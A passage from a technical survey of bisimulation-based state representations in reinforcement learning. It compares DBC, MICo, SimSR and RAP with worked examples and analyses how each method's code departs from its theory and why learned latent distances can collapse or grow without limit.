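The metric limits how much the best achievable returns can differ. If $V^*(x)$ is the highest expected return from $x$, then

$$|V^*(x_1)-V^*(x_2)|\le d^\sim(x_1,x_2).$$

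The argument follows the same rounds, and each round assumes that the inequality holds for the next observations. Under any coupling, the difference between the two expected next values is the average difference in value between paired observations, which is at most their average distance. The smallest average distance over all couplings is $W_1$. Adding the difference in rewards and taking the maximum over actions gives $d^\sim$. Two observations at distance zero therefore have the same optimal value, so merging them preserves it.

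States with the same optimal value can still be far apart under the metric. Castro gives an example with $\gamma=0.9$ in which two states both have an optimal value of $10K$, but action $a$ is best in one and action $b$ in the other. Since the metric compares the states under the same action, their distance is also $10K$, and $K$ can be arbitrarily large. The metric also depends on actions that no sensible agent would take. Two poses of a walker may be far apart only because a violent kick would end differently in each.

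It also requires a lot of computation, because each round solves one transport problem for every pair of states and every action. The park's 10.5 million latent states form about 55 trillion pairs. With continuous actions, such as the walker's six controls, finding the worst action is itself a hard problem.

### Why two views of one state are at distance zero

Luo and colleagues prove that in an exogenous block MDP, the bisimulation metric is zero between any two observations that differ only in exogenous noise. Let $x$ and $x_+$ be two such observations, with the same task-relevant state $s$ but different noise, $\xi$ and $\xi_+$. The proof goes through the rounds of the procedure above and shows that the distance between $x$ and $x_+$ stays zero in every round.

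All distances start at zero. Suppose that after $n$ rounds, every pair with the same task-relevant state $s$ is still at distance zero. In the next round, the two rewards for any action $a$ are equal, because the reward depends only on $s$ and $a$.

For the transition term, it is enough to find one coupling that costs nothing, since $W_1$ is the minimum over all couplings. Luo and colleagues use

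$$\mu(x',x'_+)=\sum_{s',\,\xi',\,\xi'_+}T(s'\mid s,a)\,T_\xi(\xi'\mid\xi)\,T_\xi(\xi'_+\mid\xi_+)\,q(x'\mid s',\xi')\,q(x'_+\mid s',\xi'_+).$$

This coupling draws the next task-relevant state $s'$ once and uses it for both observations. The two backgrounds evolve separately, each from its own noise, and the environment generates an image for each. The coupling is valid because $s'$ depends only on $s$ and $a$, which the two observations share, so each image on its own has the right distribution. The two images always have the same $s'$, so the distance between them after $n$ rounds is zero. The transition term is therefore zero for every action, and so is the distance between the original observations after $n+1$ rounds. Since this holds in every round, their distance is also zero under the final metric.

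Suppose "forward" succeeds 80% of the time in the park. The coupling uses one random draw for both copies of the agent, so both advance or both stay put, while the ducks in the two copies of the park move independently. With separate draws, the two agents would end up in different positions 32% of the time.

The proof also works for ducks that scatter when someone approaches, although such ducks fall outside the exogenous block MDP. The coupling can still draw a shared $s'$ first and then let each set of ducks react, so the bisimulation metric ignores reactive distractors too. The proof fails if a duck can block the path, because the distribution of $s'$ would then differ between the two views.

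The result covers only under-abstraction, not the distance between two different task-relevant states. That distance is positive only if some sequence of actions can produce different rewards from the two states.

### Distances for a single policy

To avoid the worst case over actions, Castro compares observations only under the actions of a given policy $\pi$. Write $R^\pi(x)$ for the expected reward at $x$ when $\pi$ chooses the action, and $P^\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ for the resulting distribution over next observations. The policy-dependent bisimulation metric is

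$$d^\pi(x_1,x_2)=|R^\pi(x_1)-R^\pi(x_2)|+\gamma\,W_1(d^\pi)\big(P^\pi(\cdot\mid x_1),P^\pi(\cdot\mid x_2)\big).$$

The distance no longer takes a maximum over actions or requires comparing the two observations under the same action. In Castro's example, an optimal policy earns $K$ at every step from both states, so their distance drops from $10K$ to zero.

The bound becomes $|V^\pi(x_1)-V^\pi(x_2)|\le d^\pi(x_1,x_2)$, where $V^\pi$ is the expected return under $\pi$. This is often more useful during training, when the critic estimates the value of the agent's current, imperfect policy. The original metric does not generally bound differences in that value.

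Luo and colleagues prove that $d^\pi$ is also zero between views of the same state, provided that $\pi$ is exo-free. An exo-free policy gives each action the same probability in both views, so the coupling can draw one action and then one $s'$ for both copies. The expected rewards are equal for the same reason. A policy that picks actions at random, independently of the image, is exo-free, and so is any policy that takes only the output of $\phi^*$ as input.

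### An optimal policy that reacts to the background

Luo and colleagues show with a counterexample that even an optimal policy can violate the condition. Improving the agent therefore doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, even though the noise has no bearing on what the agent should do.

For example, let $\gamma=0.9$. In state $s$, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action 2 gives no reward and leads to a state that gives a reward of $1/0.9\approx1.11$, after which the episode ends. The discounted return from action 2 is $0+0.9\times(1/0.9)=1$, so both actions are optimal. A policy that chooses action 1 when a duck is in view and action 2 otherwise is therefore optimal, but it is not exo-free because its choice depends on the duck.

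Compare the two views of $s$. Their immediate rewards differ by 1. One step later, the first copy of the agent has finished and earns nothing, while the second earns 1.11. The distance is therefore

$$d^\pi=|1-0|+0.9\times|0-1.11|=2.$$

The two views have equal value under the policy, and the bisimulation metric puts them at distance zero. But $d^\pi$ puts them at distance 2 from each other and each at distance 1 from the end of the episode. An encoder that reproduced these distances exactly would place the end of the episode halfway between two views of the same state.

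The example depends on an exact tie between actions. In theory, soft actor-critic's bonus for acting unpredictably rules out such policies, because the policy that maximises reward plus bonus is unique and its action probabilities depend only on $s$. But an agent partway through training has not reached that policy, and its action probabilities can depend on anything its encoder represents.

For policies that are not optimal, other metrics can have the same problem. Suppose the agent takes action 1 when it sees a duck and otherwise stands still forever, earning nothing. The two views then have values of 1 and 0 under its policy, so any distance that bounds differences in $V^\pi$ must be at least 1 between them. A distance can bound differences in the current policy's values and be zero between views only if the policy has the same value from both. Luo and colleagues point out that this also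 limits the classic theorem that merging bisimilar states preserves the action values of every policy. The theorem fails for policies that react to the noise.

### The MICo distance

The policy-dependent metric still requires the cheapest coupling, and finding it takes the full distributions over next observations. An agent usually has just one sampled next observation for each transition in its buffer. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, avoid the search by always drawing the two next observations independently. The name stands for "matching under independent couplings", and the distance is

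$$u^\pi(x_1,x_2)=|R^\pi(x_1)-R^\pi(x_2)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x_1'\sim P^\pi(\cdot\mid x_1),\;x_2'\sim P^\pi(\cdot\mid x_2)}\big[u^\pi(x_1',x_2')\big].$$

The MICo distance can be understood using two copies of the agent, one starting from each observation, with no shared randomness. It is the expected discounted sum, over all steps, of the difference between the expected rewards at their current observations. This makes it the value function of a process that moves through pairs of observations, so standard methods for learning values from samples can estimate it. For $N$ states and $A$ actions, Castro and colleagues estimate that computing it exactly takes about $N^4$ operations for a given accuracy, compared with $N^5A$ in practice for the bisimulation metric.

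The independent coupling is one of the plans that $W_1$ chooses from, so it can never be cheaper than the best one. It follows that

$$|V^\pi(x_1)-V^\pi(x_2)|\le d^\pi(x_1,x_2)\le u^\pi(x_1,x_2),$$

and MICo keeps the bound on values. What it loses is the zero. Take two task-relevant states, L and R, which pay 0 and 1. Whatever the agent does, a fair coin decides which of them comes next. Each state can appear in front of any background. Let $A$ be the MICo distance between two views of the same state, and $B$ the distance between a view of L and a view of R. Two independent coin flips agree half the time, so with $\gamma=0.9$

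$$A=0+0.9\cdot\frac{A+B}{2},\qquad B=1+0.9\cdot\frac{A+B}{2}.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $B=A+1$. Substituting this back gives $A=4.5$ and $B=5.5$.

The bisimulation metric gives a distance of 0 between a state and itself and 1 between L and R. Both states have the same distribution over next states, so the optimal coupling uses one coin for both copies, and only the immediate difference in reward remains. MICo uses a separate coin for each copy, so its distance also includes the expected discounted sum of future disagreements between the coins. This sum is the same for every pair and grows with the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, the distances are 49.5 and 50.5, so the immediate difference in reward makes up only 2% of the distance between L and R.

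The background does not affect these numbers. Even a single image of L is at distance 4.5 from itself. Castro and colleagues coined the term "diffuse metric" for a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but allows nonzero self-distances. The size of a self-distance reflects how much the future varies by chance. If the task-relevant state evolves deterministically and the policy is deterministic and exo-free, MICo is zero between views of the same state, even when the background is random. A simulated walker meets the first condition because its physics is deterministic, but soft actor-critic does not meet the second because it samples its actions from a distribution.

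### Subtracting the self-distances

In the coin example, the unwanted 4.5 is the same everywhere, so subtraction removes it. The reduced MICo distance does this for any pair:

$$\Pi u^\pi(x_1,x_2)=u^\pi(x_1,x_2)-\tfrac12\big(u^\pi(x_1,x_1)+u^\pi(x_2,x_2)\big).$$

For two views of L, this is $4.5-4.5=0$. For L and R, it is $5.5-4.5=1$. Both agree with the bisimulation metric.

The result is zero under any exo-free policy, not only in this example. Expected rewards and the probabilities of the next task-relevant states then depend only on the current task-relevant state, so $u^\pi$ also depends only on task-relevant states. Two views of the same state are therefore exactly as far from each other as each is from itself, and subtracting the self-distance gives zero.

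When Castro and colleagues defined the reduced distance in *MICo*, they did not know whether it could be negative. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* that it cannot. They started from a kernel, a measure of similarity that is high for two states with similar rewards that lead to similar states. Like every kernel, theirs corresponds to a way of placing the states as points in a space, and the reduced MICo distance equals the squared straight-line distance between those points.

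This matters for encoders because their outputs are points in such a space. Some sets of distances do not fit any arrangement of points in any number of dimensions, but the reduced MICo distance always fits one if the encoder uses squared distance. Observations at distance zero share a point, so under an exo-free policy the park's 10.5 million latent states need at most 10 points, which fit in nine dimensions. In *PAMD*, Roh, Bae and Choi (2026) describe the encoder's task for behavioural distances in general as giving each group of observations at distance zero a single representation and keeping different groups apart.

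After the subtraction, the reduced distance no longer bounds differences in value. *MICo* gives an example with two states and one action. State $x$ gives a reward of 1 and then either stays or moves to $y$, with equal probability. State $y$ gives no reward and never changes. With $\gamma=0.9$, $x$ has a value of 1.82 and $y$ has a value of 0. The MICo distance between them is also 1.82, and the self-distances are 1.06 for $x$ and 0 for $y$. Subtracting half of each self-distance gives a reduced distance of $1.82-0.53=1.29$, which is less than the difference in value. An encoder that matched it would place the two states closer together than their difference in value.

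Adding the subtracted amount back restores a valid bound:

$$|V^\pi(x_1)-V^\pi(x_2)|\le\Pi u^\pi(x_1,x_2)+\tfrac12\big(u^\pi(x_1,x_1)+u^\pi(x_2,x_2)\big).$$

In the kernel paper, Castro and colleagues state a bound with a different extra term, built from the reward differences that arise when two copies of the agent share their randomness for some number of steps and then separate for one step. In the example above, that term is 0.45, which would give a bound of 1.74, below the true difference of 1.82. The term is too small because two independent copies can stay apart for many steps after they separate. The equality with a squared distance does not depend on this bound.

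It is less clear how often, in practice, the reduced distance is smaller than the true difference in value. Castro and colleagues generated random decision processes, drew 100 random policies for each, and measured the average gap between each distance and the true difference in value. On average the reduced distance was still above the difference in value, and closer to it than either MICo or the policy-dependent metric, but many individual pairs could still violate the bound. They also used the distances to build features for predicting values in a small grid world with four rooms, where the reduced distance did about as well as the policy-dependent metric.

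Subtracting self-distances removes the effect of chance, but not the effect of a policy that reacts to the background. In the example with the two optimal actions, everything that follows each view is deterministic, so the self-distances are zero and there is nothing to subtract:

| Distance | Two views of L | L and R | Two views of one state, policy reacts to the duck | Value differences it bounds |
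|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation metric | 0 | 1 | 0 | Optimal values |
| Policy-dependent metric | 0 | 1 | 2 | Values under $\pi$ |
| MICo | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 | Values under $\pi$ |
| Reduced MICo | 0 | 1 | 2 | None without an added term |

Only the bisimulation metric is always zero between two views of the same state, whatever the policy does, and it is the hardest to estimate. All five metric-based methods that Luo and colleagues tested build on the policy-dependent metric or on MICo. Their target distances therefore depend on the agent's own policy, which takes the encoder's output as its input. If the encoder still represents the duck, the policy can react to it. This increases the target distance between the two views, even though that distance is meant to train the encoder to merge them.

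## Training an encoder to reproduce the distance

The encoder should map two images to latent states whose distance equals the target distance between the images. The agent cannot measure that target directly, because it depends on everything that might happen after the two images. Instead, the agent can train its encoder much as it trains its critic, by making its current estimate of the distance agree with what it just observed plus an estimate one step later.

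### Isometric embedding

An isometric embedding is a map that preserves distances. With $d$ for the target distance and $\delta$ for the latent distance, an encoder has this property if

$$\delta(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2))=d(x_1,x_2)\quad\text{for all } x_1,x_2.$$

Luo and colleagues use this condition to describe five published methods in one framework. Many latent distances, such as the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates), are zero only between identical vectors. With such a distance, the encoder must give two observations the same vector if their target distance is zero and different vectors if it is positive. An isometric embedding of the bisimulation metric would therefore map every view of one park position to the same vector, whether or not ducks are visible.

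The definition of $d$ also involves distances between next observations, which the agent doesn't know either. Luo and colleagues prove that under an isometric embedding, the agent can measure these in the latent space. Moving probability from one next image to another costs the distance between the images, and moving it between their latent vectors costs the same, so the cheapest plan has the same total cost. The same is true of the average distance between independent draws. This leads to a general form of the metric loss:

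$$J_{\text{M}}=\ell\Big(\delta(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2))-\big[\,|r_1-r_2|+\gamma\,\hat W\,\big]\Big).$$

Here $\hat W$ estimates the distance between the two distributions of next latent states, and $\ell$ turns the error into a penalty, for example by squaring it.

The target used to train the encoder to be isometric is computed by assuming that it already is. The critic's loss is circular in the same way, and the discount factor resolves the problem in both cases. If the loss were zero for every pair, with exact expected rewards and transition probabilities, the latent distance would satisfy the equation that defines the target distance. Because of the discount factor, that equation has only one solution, so the two distances would be equal. Whether any encoder can achieve this depends on $\delta$.

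### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Castro's work on the policy-dependent metric had already used a network that takes two encoded observations and outputs the distance between them. The drawback is that the extra network can learn the distances by itself and leave the encoder poorly organised, a failure that Roh and colleagues describe for unconstrained distance networks in general. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, removed the extra network and used the L1 distance between the latent vectors themselves. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), adds the following steps to soft actor-critic:

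1. Draw 128 transitions $(x,a,r,x')$ from the replay buffer, which holds up to a million.
2. Shuffle a copy of the batch and match it with the original, which gives 128 random pairs.
3. Encode the two current observations of each pair as $z_1$ and $z_2$, and compute $\|z_1-z_2\|_1$.
4. Feed $z_1$ and $z_2$, with their stored actions, into a transition model. For each coordinate of the next latent state, it outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a Gaussian distribution.
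5. Compute the distance between the two predicted distributions.
6. Multiply that distance by $\gamma$ and add the difference between the two stored rewards. This is the target.
7. Square the difference between the latent distance and the target, and adjust the encoder to reduce it.

For step 5, Zhang and colleagues replaced the 1-Wasserstein distance with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root. Between two Gaussians with independent coordinates it has a simple formula, so there is no need to search for the cheapest coupling:

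$$W_2=\sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\|\sigma_1-\sigma_2\|_2^2}.$$

For example, take the latent vectors $z_1=(0.9,\,0.2)$ and $z_2=(0.2,\,-0.3)$. Their L1 distance is $0.7+0.5=1.2$. Suppose the predicted means differ by 0.3 in one coordinate and 0.4 in the other, and the standard deviations are equal. Then $W_2=\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$. If the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, the target is $0.3+0.99\times0.5=0.795$ and the loss is $(1.2-0.795)^2\approx0.16$. The distance is larger than the target, so the encoder should move the two vectors closer together.

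As in self-prediction, the update treats the target as fixed, which is called stopping the gradient. The encoder can therefore move only the current latent vectors in step 7.

DBC trains its encoder with the metric loss, the critic's loss and the transition model's loss, which is a form of self-prediction. Zhang and colleagues made these updates in turn because they found a single combined loss less stable. Because all three losses train the encoder, a DBC agent's ability to ignore a background video doesn't by itself show that the distance was responsible.

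They also proved a bound on what an imperfect fit can cost. In their version, the reward difference has weight $1-c$ and the transition term has weight $c$, so no distance exceeds 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $L$ be the largest error in the latent distance for any pair. If an agent merges observations that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the optimal values change by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon+2L}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}.$$

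With $\gamma=c=0.99$, the denominator is 0.0001, so guaranteeing an error of at most 2 in the values, on a scale that runs to 100, requires $\varepsilon+L$ to be at most 0.0001. A trained network is unlikely to be that accurate on every pair. The theorem gives a reason to learn the target distance, but it guarantees little about the agents that DBC produces.

The target also changes during training, because it depends on the current policy. Zhang and colleagues argue that it stabilises once the policy converges to an optimal one. Even then, the target distance between two views of the same state may not be zero, because an optimal policy can depend on exogenous noise.

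### DBC's original experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs per task and three kinds of background. With the plain background, SLAC, which learns a model of the environment by reconstructing images, generally did best. With coloured circles drifting behind the robot, DBC's scores stayed about the same while those of other methods started to fall. With video clips from Kinetics, a large collection of human-action footage, DBC did substantially better than the other methods, which included DeepMDP and agents with reconstruction and contrastive losses.

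To see what the encoder had learned, they plotted its latent states in two dimensions, took ten neighbouring points and averaged their images. The robot came out sharp and the background blurred, so these neighbours shared a pose but had different backgrounds. This suggests that the encoder discarded background detail, but a plot of selected neighbours does not measure how much it kept.

Two further tests measured transfer. An agent trained with the drifting circles could still do its task in front of videos it had never seen. New agents also learned to stand and run using a frozen encoder that had been trained on the walker's walk task. Zhang and colleagues had predicted the second result, because standing and running depend on much the same variables as walking. They expected the encoder to fail on tasks that involve picking up objects, because those objects don't affect the reward for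 walking.

Their last experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic images. The car had to go as far as possible along a highway with 20 other vehicles, using five roof cameras that together covered 300 degrees. After 100,000 training steps, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain soft actor-critic and 107 for DeepMDP. DeepMDP's collisions were milder than DBC's, however, and the learning curves came from only three runs.

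These results made DBC a standard point of comparison, but in later and larger comparisons it did much worse.

### Other ways to estimate the target

DBC needs a transition model because its target compares whole distributions. The MICo distance compares independent draws, and one draw from each distribution gives an estimate that is correct on average. The buffer already contains such draws. In their MICo agent, Castro and colleagues therefore encode the stored next observations $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ and use

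$$|r_1-r_2|+\gamma\,\delta\big(\bar\phi(x_1'),\bar\phi(x_2')\big)$$

as the target. Here $\bar\phi$ is a target network, a copy of the encoder that the agent synchronises with the original only occasionally, so that the target doesn't move with every update. The agent needs no transition model.

Castro and colleagues first tried a squared loss, but pairs at large distances dominated the training, so they switched to the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. An error of 50 changes the encoder 100 times as strongly as an error of 0.5 under a squared loss, but only twice as strongly under a Huber loss that becomes linear at 1. The weight of the metric loss relative to the agent's main loss ranged from 0.5 for some Atari agents to 0.00001 for soft actor-critic. These weights are not directly comparable, because the main losses have different scales, but they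 show how much tuning the method can need.

Zang, Li and Wang (*SimSR*, 2021) tried both sources of next latent states. The basic version of their method encodes stored next observations, as MICo does. The full version trains several Gaussian transition models, picks one at random and draws both next latent states from it. They reasoned that stored images add a lot of redundant information to the target and that a model of the latent states would be more compact. The full version did better in most of their tests. It also worked well with a single transition model, though results then varied more between runs.

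SimSR also compares every transition in a batch with every other, whereas DBC compares each with only one. A batch of 128 therefore gives SimSR $128\times127/2=8{,}128$ distinct pairs instead of 128. Like MICo, SimSR uses a Huber loss. On some tasks, Zang and colleagues had seen the critic's loss explode when the agent discovered new behaviour, which they attributed to combining two squared errors.

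All three methods overestimate the reward difference. The target distance uses the difference between two expected rewards, $|\mathbb E[r_1]-\mathbb E[r_2]|$, but the methods compute $|r_1-r_2|$ from single transitions. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0. The true difference between a state and itself is 0, because the expected rewards are equal. But two rewards sampled from that state differ half the time, so the average sampled difference is 0.5. If this happens at every step, the discounted total with $\gamma=0.99$ is 50.

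In 2022, Chen and Pan pointed out in *Learning Representations via a Robust Behavioral Metric for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training the encoder to match the average target pushes similar states apart. The L1 distance between a vector and itself is always zero, but the average target is positive even for two copies of the same state. Training pushes two views of the same pose apart in the same way, whether or not the policy reacts to the background.

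Their own method, RAP, short for "reducing approximation gap", corrects for the variance of the rewards:

$$\big(\mathbb E[r_1]-\mathbb E[r_2]\big)^2=\mathbb E\big[(r_1-r_2)^2\big]-\operatorname{Var}[r_1]-\operatorname{Var}[r_2].$$

In the coin example, the average squared difference is 0.5 and each variance is 0.25, so the right-hand side is $0.5-0.25-0.25=0$, as it should be. A small network estimates the variances by predicting a mean and a standard deviation for the reward in each state.

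Recovering the difference itself would require a square root, which is a problem for single samples. If both sampled rewards happen to be 1, the formula gives $0-0.25-0.25=-0.5$, which has no real square root. Chen and Pan therefore move the transition term to the other side and compare squares:

$$J_{\text{RAP}}=\Big(\big[\delta(z_1,z_2)-\gamma\,\delta(\mu_1,\mu_2)\big]^2-\big[(r_1-r_2)^2-\hat v_1-\hat v_2\big]\Big)^2.$$

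Here $\hat v_1$ and $\hat v_2$ are the estimated variances. Because squaring discards the sign, a true reward difference of 0.3 gives the same loss whether the latent distance is 0.3 below the transition term or 0.3 above it.

RAP also compares only the means of the predicted next latent states, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. If one state leads left or right with equal probability and another leads straight ahead, the two predicted means can coincide even though the futures differ. This should matter little in the suite once the action is known, because its physics is deterministic.

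The table lists these choices as the original papers describe them. The last column follows Luo and colleagues' survey of the public code and omits the critic's loss, which every method uses.

| Method | Latent distance | Reward difference | Next latent states | How they are compared | Other encoder losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | L1 | Sampled | Predicted by a Gaussian model | 2-Wasserstein formula | Reward prediction, self-prediction |
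| MICo | Vector lengths plus angle | Sampled | Encoded from stored images | One draw each | None |
| SimSR | Cosine | Sampled | Drawn from one of several Gaussian models | One draw each | Self-prediction |
| RAP | Vector lengths plus angle | Sampled, minus variance | Predicted by a Gaussian model | Distance between means | Reward prediction, self-prediction |

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) still uses this approach. It trains latent distances to match a policy-dependent bisimulation target inside a world model that plans in the latent space.

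### How quickly two views move together

Suppose two views show a walker in the same pose in front of different backgrounds. The rewards are equal, the agent takes the same action in both, and the next pose is certain. For simplicity, also assume a perfect transition model and the same distance measure for current and next latent states. The untrained encoder places the two views at distance 1.

If the environment redraws the background at every step, as with flicker on a camera sensor, the current background contains no information about the next one. The transition model then predicts the same distribution for both views, so the 2-Wasserstein term is zero. The rewards are also equal, so the target is zero immediately, and one complete update would merge the two views. RAP's target is also zero because the two predicted means are equal.

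MICo and SimSR don't use this shortcut because they sample the two next latent states separately, and each has its own flicker. If two views of any given pose are 1 apart on average, the average target is $0.99\times1=0.99$.

Now suppose that a different video plays behind each walker. Both images change from step to step, but the two videos stay different, so the next latent states are about as far apart as the current ones. The target is then 0.99 times the present distance for all four methods. If each update makes the latent distance equal to the target, the distance after $n$ updates is

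$$\delta_n=0.99^n.$$

The distance halves after 69 updates and falls to 1% of its starting value after 459. Zero is the only distance that equals 0.99 times itself, so in theory the two views eventually merge.

In practice this takes much longer, because each gradient step moves the distance only part of the way to its target. If each step closes 1% of the gap, the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 per step and takes about 46,000 steps to reach 1% of its starting value. The signal is also weak. At distance 1, the error is 0.01, so the squared error is 0.0001. A pair whose latent distance is wrong by 0.3 contributes 0.09 to the loss, which is 900 times as much.

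Random pairing makes the signal even rarer. In the park, one pair in ten shows the same position, but a walker's pose varies continuously, so a batch will almost never contain exactly the same pose twice. The encoder therefore has to learn to ignore the background from pairs that differ in both pose and background.

The other losses may encourage the encoder to keep the video, since self-prediction does not penalise it for representing a familiar clip. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) makes this objection to DBC, arguing that the predictive transition model leads the encoder to capture noise that is correlated over time. It also argues that the loss does not guarantee the largest bisimulation relation, the one that merges the most observations.

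### Where the code departs from the theory

Zang and colleagues point out that DBC uses L1 distance between current latent states but straight-line distance in the 2-Wasserstein formula for next states. The example assumed the same measure for both. If two vectors of 50 coordinates differ by 0.1 in each, their L1 distance is 5 and their straight-line distance is $0.1\times\sqrt{50}\approx0.71$. The target for two views in front of persistent videos would then be $0.99\times0.71\approx0.70$, or 14% of the current distance instead of 99%. This would quickly remove the noise, but it would also remove real differences between poses that affect the reward only several steps later.

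Chen and Pan argue that switching to the 2-Wasserstein distance invalidates almost all of the theory, including the guarantee that a target distance exists. This seems too strong, because if both sides use the same distance $d$, each round still multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so there is exactly one solution. The problem arises when the two sides use different kinds of distance.

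DBC's public code departs from the paper again. Luo and colleagues found that it replaces both the L1 distance and the absolute reward difference with a Huber distance. For each coordinate, this is half the squared difference if the absolute difference is below 1, and the absolute difference minus 0.5 otherwise, so a reward difference of 0.3 counts as only 0.045. The code averages both the latent distance and the transition term over coordinates, but it doesn't apply the Huber formula to the transition term.

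This can reverse the effect on the two views. Suppose that they differ by 0.1 in every coordinate and that the predicted next latent states do too, with equal standard deviations. The latent distance is $0.1^2/2=0.005$, but the target is $0.99\times0.1=0.099$, about 20 times as large. To match it, the encoder would have to increase the difference to 0.44 in every coordinate. In this example, the loss as coded would push the views apart until they differed by 50 in each coordinate. The encoder cannot go that far because its last layer limits the size of its outputs, and the other losses also affect where the views end up. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's later variant, DBC-normed, applies the Huber formula to the transition term too, so the target is again 0.99 times the present distance.

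Another gap in all four methods is that the policy-dependent metric and MICo describe the current policy, while the replay buffer contains actions chosen by older ones. Soft actor-critic corrects for this when training its critic by sampling the next action from the current policy, but the metric losses use stored actions and rewards without any such correction. Suppose that early in training, the agent fell over whenever a red car appeared. Those falls stay in the buffer after the agent has stopped reacting to cars, and they continue to raise the target distance between views with and without a red car.

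Castro and colleagues proved that learning from sampled pairs converges to the MICo distance if the current policy generates the data and the reward depends only on the state. The condition on the reward is also doubtful in these experiments. In Luo and colleagues' setup, the agent repeats each action for two to eight steps and receives the sum of the rewards, so the recorded reward depends partly on the action.

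Errors in the transition model accumulate just as errors in the reward difference do. If the model overestimates the distance between next latent states by 0.01 at every step, the latent distance ends up too large by $0.99\times0.01/(1-0.99)=0.99$. For two views of one pose, whose true distance is zero, this would undo nearly all of the shrinkage in the example.

RAP's code raises a more basic doubt about whether metric learning explains its performance. Its latent distance combines the lengths of two vectors with the angle between them, and only the angle depends on their directions. In the code that Luo and colleagues ran, the angle has a weight of 0.000001. They judge that this "almost disables metric learning", yet RAP performed best of the methods they tested on most image-based tasks.

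## Keeping latent distances from collapsing or growing without limit

The target in the metric loss contains latent distances from one step later, so an error in their overall scale can feed back into the next target. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) analyses how this can make DBC fail, either because the encoder's outputs collapse to a single point or because their norms (the lengths of the latent vectors) grow without limit.

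### Collapse when rewards do not differ

The policy-dependent metric depends only on the rewards that the current policy earns. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that these rewards limit every distance:

$$d^\pi(x_1,x_2)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{x,y}|R^\pi(x)-R^\pi(y)|.$$

Suppose a robot earns a reward only while it stands upright, and the untrained agent never gets it to stand. Every reward is zero, so every target distance is zero, and an encoder that maps all images to one vector matches them exactly. DBC's other losses don't prevent this collapse, because a constant representation also satisfies them when every reward is the same.

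Rare rewards help only a little. If transitions are deterministic, the distance between two observations is their difference in reward plus $\gamma$ times the distance between the next two observations. Now average over random pairs from the agent's long-run experience. The next pairs have the same distribution as the current ones, so the average distance $\bar D$ and the average reward difference $\bar r$ satisfy

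$$\bar D=\bar r+\gamma\bar D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar D=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the agent earns a reward of 1 on one step in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, the rewards at two random steps differ by about 0.0002 on average. With $\gamma=0.99$, the average distance is then 0.02, out of a maximum of 100. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong measured both averages while training on a pole-balancing task, and the ratio between them settled at the value given by the formula.

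Neither a low metric loss nor insensitivity to the background rules out collapse. The loss is close to zero when the latent distances and their targets shrink together, and a collapsed encoder discards task-relevant information as well as distractors.

A collapse can also sustain itself. The policy takes the latent vector as input, so it can no longer respond to the robot's pose and is less likely to find the rewards that would separate the poses again. Zhang and colleagues' proof that DBC converges assumes that the policy keeps improving. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that a policy cannot be relied on to improve when its input carries no information. They add a reward for reaching unpredictable situations and a loss for predicting actions, both of which create differences that the task's reward doesn't supply.

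### Growth when the transition model overshoots

DBC's target uses predicted next latent states, and its loss doesn't keep those predictions within the region that real observations occupy. Suppose the predicted next vectors of each pair are 1.02 times as far apart as the current ones. Even if the rewards are equal, the target is $0.99\times1.02=1.0098$ times the current distance. If each update fully matched the target, distances would double every 71 updates. The transition model's own loss doesn't reverse this, because the model learns to predict the encoder's outputs, which are also moving outwards.

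With $\gamma=0.99$, an overshoot of just over 1% is enough to start the growth. Some pairs do move apart, such as a walker about to stumble and one about to take a clean step. But real next observations come from the same set as current ones, so the largest distance in that set cannot keep growing from one step to the next. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that if the model's predictions also stay within a bounded set of valid latent states, exactly one distance satisfies the target equation, and that distance is bounded. If the predictions leave the set at any point in training, the distances may diverge.

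On a pole-balancing task where the agent received a reward only while the pole was within 0.12 degrees of vertical, 1% of the usual range, DBC's norms exploded and its returns diverged. Sparse rewards should make the target distances small, so the growth probably came from the transition term. The mismatched distances in DBC's code may have contributed, because they can make the target larger than the current distance even with a perfect model.

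### Bounding the target distance

The true target distance cannot grow in this way. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two observations. The reward term is at most $R_{\max}-R_{\min}$, the range of possible rewards. The transition term is $\gamma$ times an average of distances between next observations, so it is at most $\gamma D$. Therefore

$$D\le(R_{\max}-R_{\min})+\gamma D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}=C.$$

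With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound $C$ is 100. Two observations are that far apart only if one leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0 at every step. If the agent repeats each action four times and receives the sum of the rewards, the summed reward ranges from 0 to 4 and the bound is 400. Luo and colleagues note that the same argument applies to the distances used in MICo, SimSR and RAP.

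Max normalisation imposes this bound on the encoder. Two vectors of length at most $C/2$ are at most $C$ apart, so it shortens any latent vector $\psi$ that is longer than $C/2$ and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$\operatorname{MaxNorm}(\psi)=\begin{cases}\psi & \text{if }\|\psi\|<C/2,\\[4pt] \dfrac{C}{2}\,\dfrac{\psi}{\|\psi\|} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

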